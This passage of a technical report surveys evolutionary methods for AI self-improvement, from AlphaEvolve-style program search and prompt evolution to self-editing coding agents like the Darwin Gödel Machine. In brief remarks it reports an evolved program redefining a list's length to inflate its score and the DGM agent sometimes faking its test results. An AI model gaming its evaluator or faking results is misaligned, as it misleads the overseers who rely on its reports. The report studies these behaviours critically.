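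By late 2026 these bounds were no longer the most advanced results in AI mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model produced results on ten open problems in August 2026, all with certificates from the proof checker Lean. They included a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, a longstanding problem about infinite groups.

All the mathematical results are degree 1 self-improvement, because a better sphere packing, for example, doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next one. Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing infrastructure, where the case for degree 2 is stronger.

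### Testing what selection adds

A language model can write many programs without evolution, and an evaluator can pick the best. To test whether evolution adds to this, Novikov and colleagues turned it off in AlphaEvolve and gave the model the same starting program every time. Averaged over three runs, this version did worse than the full system on both tasks they tried, matrix multiplication and kissing numbers.

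But the test did more than remove evolutionary selection, in which the search favours programs that score well. It also stopped the model from building on earlier programs.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, came closer to separating the two. One of their baselines, independent sampling, repeatedly asks the model for a new program and keeps the best. The other, sequential sampling, generates 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran successfully, and includes them in the prompt for the next 20. It starts afresh after ten such generations. Sequential sampling builds on earlier programs, but a high score doesn't improve a program's chance of being picked. However, the prompt includes the scores, so the language model can still favour the better examples.

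Outside researchers do not have a version of AlphaEvolve they can take apart, so the comparison used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI. ShinkaEvolve rejects candidates that resemble earlier ones and learns which language models to call. Two of the three people who ran the comparison had ties to Sakana AI, so they had little reason to make ShinkaEvolve look bad. They also adjusted its settings because the defaults were not competitive.

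All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, with 20 dollars of model calls for each of nine mathematical problems from the original AlphaEvolve work. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine, and independent sampling did so on four. Six of the problems show the range of outcomes:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve (budget unknown) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
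|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
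| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

ShinkaEvolve nearly tied with sequential sampling, with an average rank of 1.9 against 1.8, while independent sampling averaged 2.3. Each ShinkaEvolve result comes from a single run, because running all the methods cost more than $70 per problem. Luck could therefore have changed several of the rankings.

The kissing number problem provides the main evidence that selection helps. AlphaEvolve reached 593, while both baselines stopped at 438, far below the 592 that mathematicians already had. But ShinkaEvolve also selects for fitness and reached only 402, so selection alone cannot explain AlphaEvolve's success. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts. Its users also changed the problem by fixing the number of spheres in advance and scoring each arrangement by how much the spheres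 overlapped, so the search could favor arrangements that were close to valid.

The results on the nine problems therefore show that fitness selection adds little on a budget of 20 dollars, but not what it adds in a long, expensive run. Gideoni and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold at larger budgets. They cite later work on proving theorems, at hundreds of dollars per experiment, in which a very simple evolutionary system was competitive with AlphaEvolve. That is evidence against the need for elaborate machinery, but it doesn't show whether selection is needed, because the simple system was still evolutionary.

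Tests outside mathematics gave similar results. Each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems that call for good approximate solutions, with 50 programs per problem. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for machine learning competitions, on six of ten such competitions with a 24-hour limit. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two, so building on earlier programs clearly helped in these competitions, even when the search chose them at random.

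Results from other open-source systems do not change this conclusion. OpenEvolve, a reimplementation of AlphaEvolve with a MAP-Elites-style archive, ran successfully on six of the nine mathematical problems and generally ranked below the baselines, although it used different language models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an island-based system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Under matched conditions, the system outperformed OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine. This suggests that the design of an evolutionary system has some effect on its results, but comparing evolutionary systems with each other can't show how much they gain from evolution.

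### Changing the problem

For one problem, an uncertainty inequality, a change in how people formulated it had a larger effect than the choice of search method. The inequality limits how soon a function and its Fourier transform (its description as a sum of waves) can both become permanently non-negative. A search can lower the upper bound on a constant in the inequality by constructing a suitable function. The AlphaEvolve formulation built this function from four fixed polynomials, and the search chose the weight of each. Starting from a published bound of 0.3523, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3521.

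Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. The human reformulation improved the bound well over ten times as much as any of the searches had.

Neither figure is a record. Georgiev and colleagues note that mathematicians had already reached 0.32831 with a different family of polynomials and had announced 0.3102. When Georgiev's team gave AlphaEvolve that family, its bound fell to 0.3216. AlphaEvolve's original 0.3521 therefore improved on one published construction but not on the best known result, and most of its later progress came from a formulation that people supplied.

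The wording of the prompt can also determine the result of a comparison. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert advice, such as placing circles at the corners and using particular optimisation software. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in three runs out of three. With a prompt that only stated the task, it did so in one out of three. Three runs are too few for a precise estimate, but they show how easily gains from the prompt can be mistaken for gains from the search. The same advice made both baselines slightly worse, perhaps because it was written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes.

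### When the evaluator is noisy

Selection is less reliable when the search evolves agent scaffolds than when it evolves programs that pack circles. A circle-packing program's answer gets the same score every time it is checked, but a scaffold's score can vary because the language model inside it may answer the same question differently on each attempt. The search may therefore choose a scaffold that scored well by luck.

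Suppose 50 scaffolds are equally good and each has a 40% chance of answering any question correctly. If each scaffold answers 90 questions, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The highest of the 50 scores will typically be around 52%. Selecting that scaffold will look like a gain of 12 points, but its expected score on new questions is still 40%.

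Gideoni and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They compared scaffolds from ShinkaEvolve, from an earlier system called ADAS and from independent sampling, all built around the same small language model. The searches used 30 questions from the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, with three attempts at each. On the 2025 questions, accuracy fell by more than 10% for every search method. It fell by only about 5% for a human-designed scaffold that asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. This majority vote also beat all the evolved scaffolds on the 2025 questions.

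The 2025 questions may have been harder, but that can't explain the whole drop, because the chosen scaffolds also scored lower when the researchers tested them ten times on the original questions. In those tests, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold was no better than the one from independent sampling, with an estimated 49% chance of beating it in any single comparison.

Improving the evaluation procedure helped more than improving the search. Retesting the most promising scaffolds on more attempts before choosing one let independent sampling find a scaffold that performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. Degree 3 claims depend on comparisons like this. Reporting only a search's best score on a small test set tends to exaggerate its gains.

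### What changes during a run

Final scores don't show how a search reached them. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 complete runs of four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. The runs covered six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems, with five language models used across them, and each run lasted 100 rounds. The researchers had a language model sort every edit into one or more of nine types. On a sample of 200 edits, the model's labels agreed substantially with those of a person who had not seen the model's labels.

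The most common type of edit was tuning, which changes numerical settings such as a step size or the number of attempts. The edits most likely to raise the score were of other types:

- Adding an external software library raised the odds of an improvement by a factor of 3.6. This figure rests on only 104 edits, and the language model's labels were unreliable for this type.
- Making the program more efficient raised the odds by a factor of 1.6.
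- Changing the program's overall structure also raised them by a factor of about 1.6, on the basis of more than a thousand edits.

The searches also often restored code they had deleted. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that an edit added were exact copies of lines that an earlier edit in the same line of descent had deleted, and the typical gap between deletion and return was only five rounds. The share of copied lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Some of this repetition may be useful, since restoring a line can undo a bad change.

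In runs of 100 rounds, the best final program typically descended from the starting program through only six edits in the mathematical tasks and four in the programming contests. Most of the other rounds went into branches that did not lead to the best program. AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication result came from a line of 15 edits, so these short runs may understate what a larger search can build up.

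To measure how much of the progress came from tuning numerical settings, the researchers took programs from the middle of evolutionary runs, froze their structure, and adjusted only those settings. They used Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that chooses each new trial based on earlier ones. With just 24 trials per program, this improved 22 of 36 programs. The tuned program was at least as good as the best program from the whole run in 13 of the 15 cases where they compared the two. On one geometry task, evolution had reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning a program from the middle of the same run produced a score of 0.886.

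On mathematical tasks, then, a language model is often an inefficient way to adjust numbers. Evolution may still have found the structure that made the tuning worthwhile, so it would make sense to evolve the structure first and then tune the numbers with a conventional optimiser.

In the programming contests, another weakness was overfitting to the public tests. The searches received scores on these tests, but the contests rank programs on private ones. When Pelleriti and colleagues scored the evolved programs on the private tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved their public scores, but OpenEvolve's private rating rose by 1,606 points while ShinkaEvolve's fell by 1,610.

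### Who deserves the credit?

The language model supplies most of the ideas. Pelleriti and colleagues reran the prompts that had produced 36 edits, each of which had set a new record in its run. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically achieved 76% of the original score. So a record-setting edit is often one of many good answers the model could have given, although the prompt already contained the results of earlier rounds.

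A stronger model also lets the search find solutions that a weaker one misses. On the first autocorrelation inequality, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but could still beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Using some cheap models alongside a strong one sometimes improved the results, probably because their suggestions, though weaker, were more varied.

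The evaluator makes these ideas usable because it can reject any number of bad programs without human help. It also has to reward partial progress. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about covering points with as few planes as possible. The AlphaEvolve team noticed that the system kept trying new ideas with no indication of which were promising, because the score gave no credit for coming close. The mathematician working on the problem asked about partial scores, and the team proposed favouring arrangements that covered almost all the points with fewer planes. A badly designed evaluator can reward cheating. In another experiment, a program defined a new kind of list and changed the meaning of the list's length to raise its score.

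People contribute more to these searches than the word "autonomous" suggests. Bäuerle and colleagues studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months, or about 200 each. The mathematicians repeatedly stopped runs to restate the problem, close loopholes or change the scoring. Expert knowledge could decide the outcome. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number up to some limit. It failed to beat the known bound of 2.6571 on its own, but reached 2.6390 after the researchers gave it code for a classical construction. In another case, it found a better construction after the researchers told it only that one existed.

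Selection has the weakest evidence of the four. Building on earlier programs helps, especially when a task takes many steps, but with small budgets, choosing them by fitness has shown little advantage over choosing them at random. Selection could matter more in long searches, where improvements have time to accumulate and a random choice would often lose them. The most direct test would be to run AlphaEvolve at its full budget with randomly chosen parents and the same model, prompt and evaluator.

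## Which parts of a model's design have been chosen by evolution?

Researchers have also used evolution to choose parts of AI systems themselves, including network layouts, training rules, recipes for combining existing models, and prompts. A better layout, training rule or recipe would count as degree 2 self-improvement, and a better prompt for a frozen model would count as degree 3.

### Network architecture

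A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and the operations they perform. In evolutionary architecture search, each candidate is an architecture, and its fitness is how well a network with that architecture performs after training. The search takes a lot of compute because every candidate needs its own training run.

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, evolved AmoebaNet, the first evolved image classifier to beat hand-designed ones. Their search kept a population of 100 architectures. In each round it drew 25 at random, copied the best with one small change, trained the copy and removed the oldest member of the population. An architecture that scored well by luck therefore disappeared unless its descendants, which were trained separately, also scored well. A scaled-up AmoebaNet correctly classified 83.9%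 of ImageNet benchmark images, a record at the time.

People had already made most of the design decisions. The search space came from an earlier project, which fixed the overall stack of layers and provided a short list of standard operations. Evolution was used only to design two small modules that the network repeats many times. In the same search space, evolution improved faster than reinforcement learning early on, but the two methods ended with similar accuracy.

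The next step was to evolve the Transformer, which people had designed in 2017. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) included the original design in the starting population. The search reached a perplexity of 4.50 on a translation task, compared with 5.23 when it started from random architectures. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. At large sizes, the evolved version matched the original's quality with half the computation.

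*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) gave evolution more freedom by letting it rearrange basic mathematical operations. This search also had to start from the Transformer, because 78% of random programs of similar length broke down within five minutes of training.

| | AmoebaNet | Evolved Transformer | Primer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices open to evolution | Contents of two repeated modules | Layer types and connections | Low-level operations |
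| Score | Accuracy on small images | Perplexity in English–German translation | Perplexity in English text after a fixed amount of training |
| Cost of the search | 450 GPUs for about 7 days | 200 Google AI chips, up to $150,000 | About 25,000 candidates, averaging 1.1 hours each |

The dollar figure comes from *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021), which describes a search method that uses gradients instead of evolution. One run cost about $1,250 and produced a network that did slightly better than the Evolved Transformer in three of four comparisons.

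At 500 million weights, Primer matched the quality of a standard Transformer with less than a quarter of the computation. The researchers tested its many changes separately and found that two produced most of the gain. Some of the others made no difference, and one generally made the model worse.

The more effective of the two was squared ReLU. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Squared ReLU then squares the result, so −2 becomes 0 and 3 becomes 9. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 models use it, as does RWKV-7, the recurrent network from the EGGROLL experiments. But most large language models use a hand-designed alternative called SwiGLU, and none of the three evolved architectures became standard.

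### Learning rules

In 2020, Google researchers working on AutoML-Zero tried to evolve the whole learning process, including the optimiser, which is the rule that turns the slopes from backpropagation into changes to the weights. Each candidate was a program with separate parts for setting up its memory, making predictions and learning from the right answers. The programs started out empty, were built from basic mathematical operations, and were scored on their accuracy on small image-sorting tasks. The search rediscovered simple neural networks trained by backpropagation. Evolution could therefore find a learning rule with little human guidance, but people had already used that rule for decades.

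A more practical result followed in 2023, when another Google team evolved an optimiser called Lion. They started from AdamW, the usual optimiser for large models, and scored each variant by how well it trained small networks. They then tested promising variants on larger tasks and simplified the winner by hand. The search took roughly 3,000 chip-days. Apart from a term that gradually shrinks the weights, Lion's rule is:

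change in weight = −η × sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

Here g is the current slope, m is a running average of earlier slopes, and η is the step size. If m is 4 and g is −6, the sum is 3.6 − 0.6 = 3. The sum is positive, so the weight falls by η. It would fall by the same amount if the sum were 0.003, because Lion uses only the sign. Lion stores one running average for each weight instead of AdamW's two, which saves 28 gigabytes of memory for a model with 7 billion weights at four bytes per number.

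In Google's tests, Lion clearly beat AdamW on several image tasks, but its gains on language were smaller. MosaicML used it to train its MPT-7B language model in 2023. However, AdamW remained the usual choice, and its most prominent new alternative is a hand-designed optimiser called Muon. In 2025, Moonshot AI used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights.

More recent work evolves optimisers that themselves learn. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) started with an evolutionary algorithm and a small neural network that adjusted its settings during a run. This optimiser searches for the lowest point of a function using only the function's values. Such optimisers do not train large networks. A frozen language model then rewrote the optimiser, acting as a "task agent" that edited its code and a "hyper agent" that edited both the task agent's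 instructions and its own.

Yu and colleagues chose the benchmark functions and the scoring formula. After 100 rounds, the average score had risen from 0.883 to 0.967 out of 1, compared with 0.894 for the best existing optimiser. They call this a 121.7% improvement, but they get that figure by comparing the two optimisers' leads over the weakest competitor. They also scored candidates on the test functions during the search, which may have inflated the final result. They did not run the system with the hyper agent's self-editing turned off, so the experiment can't show whether self-editing helped.

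### Merging existing models

Model merging combines the weights of existing models without further training. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) used evolution to choose the proportions. To make a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese, they merged a Japanese model with two English maths models, all fine-tuned from the same base.

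In their simplest encoding, each source model gets two numbers, a weight and a density. A merge of one Japanese model and one maths model is therefore a list of four numbers, such as (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5). The list becomes a model as follows:

1. Subtract the base model from each source to find the changes that fine-tuning made.
2. Keep a random share of the changes, equal to the density, and set the rest to zero. Divide the changes that remain by the density to compensate.
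3. Multiply each source's changes by its weight.
4. Where the sources push in opposite directions, keep only the stronger direction. Add the result to the base.

Suppose one of the network's weights is 1.00 in the base model, 1.20 in the Japanese model and 0.95 in the maths model. The changes from the base are +0.20 and −0.05. If both survive step 2, they become +0.25 and −0.10, and step 3 turns them into +0.225 and −0.07. Because these have opposite signs, the merge keeps only the larger change, and the new weight is 1.225. The merge uses the same four settings for all 7 billion weights.

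An evolution strategy called CMA-ES then searches for a better list, starting at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). For four numbers, it tries eight random variations per round, so a budget of 1,000 trials allows 125 rounds. Each variation produces a merged model, whose fitness is its accuracy on 1,069 maths problems in Japanese. If the best lists have Japanese densities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the centre of the next round moves towards 0.7. CMA-ES also learns how widely to vary each number and which numbers to change together.

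The real merge used all three source models, so its recipe had six numbers. It scored 52.0% on 250 separate test problems, while the source models scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%. Merging the same models with settings from a popular guide gave 35.2%, and fine-tuning a single source model on the 1,069 problems gave at most 43.2%. Tuning the recipe clearly helped, but a comparison with one fixed recipe can't show that evolution was the best way to tune it. People also chose which models to merge, and in a slightly modified version of the method, adding eight irrelevant models cut accuracy from 50.0% to 40.8%.

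Akiba and colleagues also evolved the path that information takes through the layers of two models. The resulting model scored 36.4% with this method alone and 55.2% when one of the two was the merged model. In a test with larger models, the evolved path skipped one layer of a maths model. Deleting only that layer from the original maths model raised its score from 8% to 10%.

The merged models solved problems that none of their source models had solved. An answer counted only if its reasoning was in Japanese, so a model needed both to solve the problem and to reason in Japanese. The source models already had these abilities between them, but no single one was good at both.

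A merge can't supply an ability that only emerges when a model learns two tasks together. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) studied models trained to answer questions about another model's internal signals. A model trained on two such tasks at once could extract a secret word 23.7% of the time, though it hadn't been trained to do so. Models trained on either task alone succeeded at most 9.5% of the time, and the best merge of the two succeeded 12.6% of the time. The merge fell short because even the best weighted sum of the two models' changes could reproduce only 37% of the jointly trained model's changes, measured by squared length, so no search over the mixing weights could have recovered the rest.

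A separate experiment used models with a harmful trait that had emerged from narrow training. Merged models kept 83–96% of the trait when both parents had it, but only about 1% when one parent had it and the two were mixed equally. Zhou and Rodolà merged adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights, so the results may differ for whole models.

Merging is used in commercial development, but it doesn't require evolution. Cohere's model report, *Command A* (2025), describes merging specialist models by weighted averaging, with the mixing weights chosen by manual search. More complex merging methods brought no significant improvement. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bayesian optimisation finds mixing weights of competitive quality in far fewer trials than evolution. Bayesian optimisation works poorly for layer paths, where evolution may still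 have an advantage.

### Prompts

A prompt takes the least computation to evolve of any part of an AI system, because changing it requires no training. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that combines evolution with written feedback. The user supplies a starting prompt, a set of tasks and a scoring function. GEPA runs the prompt on a few tasks, then shows a language model what happened, including details such as error messages. The language model diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same few tasks, GEPA scores it on a larger set and adds it to the archive.

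GEPA chooses parents from the prompts that have the best score on at least one task. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, and prompt B solves only task 4. Always choosing the prompt with the best average would ignore B, but GEPA sometimes builds on it. On four benchmarks, GEPA's rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always choosing the best prompt. Keeping variety helped, but the comparison didn't include choosing parents at random.

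GEPA's best-known result is a comparison with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the experiments on evolution strategies. Both started from Qwen3 8B, but GRPO changed its weights and GEPA only its prompts:

| | Untrained | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six benchmarks | 45.2% | 48.9% | 54.9% |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% |
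| Attempts used for each benchmark | – | 24,000 | 1,839–7,051 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six benchmarks, with far fewer attempts. But GRPO had less information to learn from, since it received only scores. It also gained only one point on HotpotQA and lost one on a test of following instructions, so it may not have been a strong baseline. GRPO did better on AIME, where success depends more on reasoning than on knowing how to approach the task. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) suggests that GEPA can also fall behind because it makes a few large changes rather than many small ones.

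Some of the improvement from GEPA comes from better answer formatting. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 85.2% to 90.8%. The evolved prompt specified the expected answer format, which turned near misses into exact matches. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) found that GEPA made Qwen3 8B better at noughts and crosses, but the model still played much worse than a simple program and needed changes to its weights to close the gap.

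Improving an agent repeatedly is harder than improving it once. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) ran GEPA on an agent that works in a computer terminal. Its success rate rose from 62.5% to 70.8% on the original tasks. When the researchers added new tasks, it scored 54.5% on the combined set, below the unimproved agent's 56.8%. The prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103 and contained details from particular tasks. The percentages are consistent with 22 tasks run twice each, which would make the gap a single run, but there is no sign that the first gain carried over. A second round of GEPA on the combined set raised the score to 72.7%, though the researchers' own commercial method did best.

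GEPA was still in regular use in late 2026, and its prompts work with models that nobody can retrain from outside.

### Has anyone closed the loop?

If a language model discovered an optimiser that halved the cost of training, its developers could train a stronger model for the same money, and that model might then discover an even better one. The search that found Lion could not start such a loop, because it generated candidates by random mutation rather than with a trained model. In systems like AlphaEvolve, a language model writes the candidates, so the loop is now possible in principle.

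No published experiment appears to have shown that one search improved the next, but there are smaller versions of this process. Lange, Tian and Tang (2024), in *Evolution Transformer*, trained a network to act as an evolutionary algorithm by imitating existing ones, and it outperformed standard evolutionary algorithms on simulated robot control. They also proposed training such a network from its own search runs, but people still designed that training procedure.

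Prompt evolution can also influence a model's weights. *P^2O* (2026) alternates between evolving prompts and training the model to do as well without them. However, only part of the gain carries over when the prompts draw out reasoning that the model can't yet produce by itself.

Yu and colleagues' system edits its own instructions, which makes it look the most like a closed loop, but it never uses the optimisers it produces to train the language model that writes the edits. That model is therefore no more capable after round 100 than it was at the start.

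## Can an agent improve itself by evolving its own code?

A coding agent's scaffold is itself a program, so developers can have the agent edit it. An evolutionary search over such agents is unusual because each candidate also writes the next ones. A change that makes an agent a better programmer may therefore improve the next change it makes to its own code.

### From proofs to tests

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003 as an ideal form of this idea. The machine starts with axioms that describe its code, hardware, surroundings and goal. One part of the program works on the goal while another searches for proofs. The machine rewrites itself only once it has proved that switching to the new code now serves the goal better than keeping the old code and searching further. A rewrite can change anything, including the proof search.

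The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey Schmidhuber co-wrote, traces the idea to Gödel's 1931 work. Gödel encoded logical statements as whole numbers, which let a statement refer to other statements, including itself. A program can similarly treat its own code as data.

A modern agent can almost never prove that a change to itself will be useful. To prove that a tool for running tests would help, for example, it would have to derive from axioms how a network with billions of weights will respond to the tool's description on tasks it has not yet seen. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a testing tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another, so the practical way to find out whether a change helps is to try it.

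An agent that changes its own code without first proving that the changes help needs a reliable way to evaluate them. In the early 1980s, a program called EURISKO could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but according to Ren and colleagues it depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove bad rules. Coding benchmarks can evaluate changes automatically, since each task comes with tests that a solution either passes or fails.

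### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps the self-rewriting of the Gödel machine and replaces the proof with a benchmark score. Zhang and colleagues started it with one deliberately simple agent. It consisted of a frozen model, a tool for running commands, and an editor that could only display or overwrite whole files. The DGM then repeats five steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The DGM draws an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few children.
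2. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up like a feature request for a software project.
3. **Make the change.** The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Test in stages.** The child first attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On the SWE-bench benchmark, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two attempts another 140.
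5. **Update the archive.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored below its parent.

In step 1, an agent's chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor rises steeply with the score, and the second shrinks with each working child. With three invented agents in the archive, the chances are as follows:

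| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.500 × 1/5 = 0.100 | 25.5% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 × 1 = 0.269 | 68.5% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.047 × 1/2 = 0.024 | 6.0% |

B is the most likely parent, even though A scores higher, because B has no children yet. C still has a small chance. Giving lower-scoring agents a chance mattered in practice, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents.

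In step 2, o1 also receives the benchmark's hidden tests, so it could have included answers in its proposals. The researchers inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

### What 80 rounds achieved

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix reported problems in real Python projects. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in six languages, and most of the exercises need changes to only one file. The starting agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, and after 80 rounds the DGM's best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, the score more than doubled, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

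The changes were sensible but familiar. The agent changed its editor so it could show a range of lines and replace a piece of text instead of a whole file. It also added a retry for when its solution was empty or changed only the tests. Later versions made several attempts, used a model to pick the best one, and took earlier failures into account.

OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, had already solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same model. The search therefore brought a crude agent up to roughly the standard of a good human design of the time. One run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. The better agents also generally cost more to run, so some of the gain may come from extra computation per task.

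To find out which parts of the DGM mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran it with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row matters most for self-improvement. In that version the agents still evolve, but the original agent does all the editing, so a better agent can't make better changes. That version's gains tapered off early. The full DGM also produced working children more often. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of its children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent did the editing. Both results support the claim in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's plain-language account of the project, that an agent with better coding scores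 is also better at improving itself. In the same account, Sakana AI acknowledges that the agent sometimes faked its test results.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck alone probably doesn't explain a ten-point gap. But the weaker versions appear to have had only one run each, and on SWE-bench a full run cost more than twice as much as a run with the starting agent as editor. The starting agent was also an unusually poor editor that had to rewrite a whole file to change one line, so replacing it with almost any better editor should have helped.

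Without an archive (last row), a single bad change handicaps every later agent, and the Polyglot score did not improve. None of the four versions chose parents at random, however, so the table doesn't show whether selecting them by score adds much. Results from simple baselines had already raised that question for program search.

### Do the changes carry over to other models?

Zhang and colleagues put other models into the evolved agents without any further search:

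| Benchmark used in the search | Model put into the agent | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench helped a newer model even more than the one it evolved with, which suggests that the crude starting tools had limited the newer model's performance. The agent evolved on Polyglot raised other models' scores by only about one point, so most of its gain seems to have been specific to o3-mini. The SWE-bench agent also raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, nearly as much as evolving on Polyglot did. The Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score by only 4.5 points.

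The headline scores come from older models. The SWE-bench run used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. On Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agents and o3-mini, from January 2025, solved the tasks. Newer models reach higher scores without evolution. *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that an unevolved agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 52.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, and it lists a published score of 71.8% for OpenHands with GPT-5. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an unevolved agent with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, solved 68.3% of a 60-task subset. Some of these models may have seen the public benchmark tasks in training. Even so, replacing the model has raised SWE-bench scores at least as much as 80 rounds of scaffold evolution did.

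The DGM could not do anything like that for itself, because its model's weights were frozen. It could change only the agent's own code. The benchmark, the rules for choosing parents and keeping children, and the o1 diagnosis step were also fixed.

### Hyperagents: editing the editor

The DGM assumes that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at modifying itself. This is reasonable when the tasks involve coding, but learning to write better poetry does not teach an agent to improve its own program. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted largely at Meta, tried to remove this assumption.

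A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the job, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. The meta agent can read the earlier agents and their results, and it decides what to change without a separate diagnosis step. Its original instruction was a single line telling it to modify any part of the code. It did not control the model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the choice of parents.

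The researchers ran each method five times and reported the median. For coding, they used the same models as the DGM's Polyglot run. In the other domains, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the changes:

| Domain | Starting agent | Hyperagents | DGM | Human-designed comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot coding | 8.4% | 26.7% | 30.7% | – |
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0% | 71.0% | 59.0%, after adaptation by hand | 63.0% |
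| Writing reward functions for a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348, after adaptation by hand | 0.348 |
| Grading olympiad mathematics | 0% | 61.0% | – | 67.0% |

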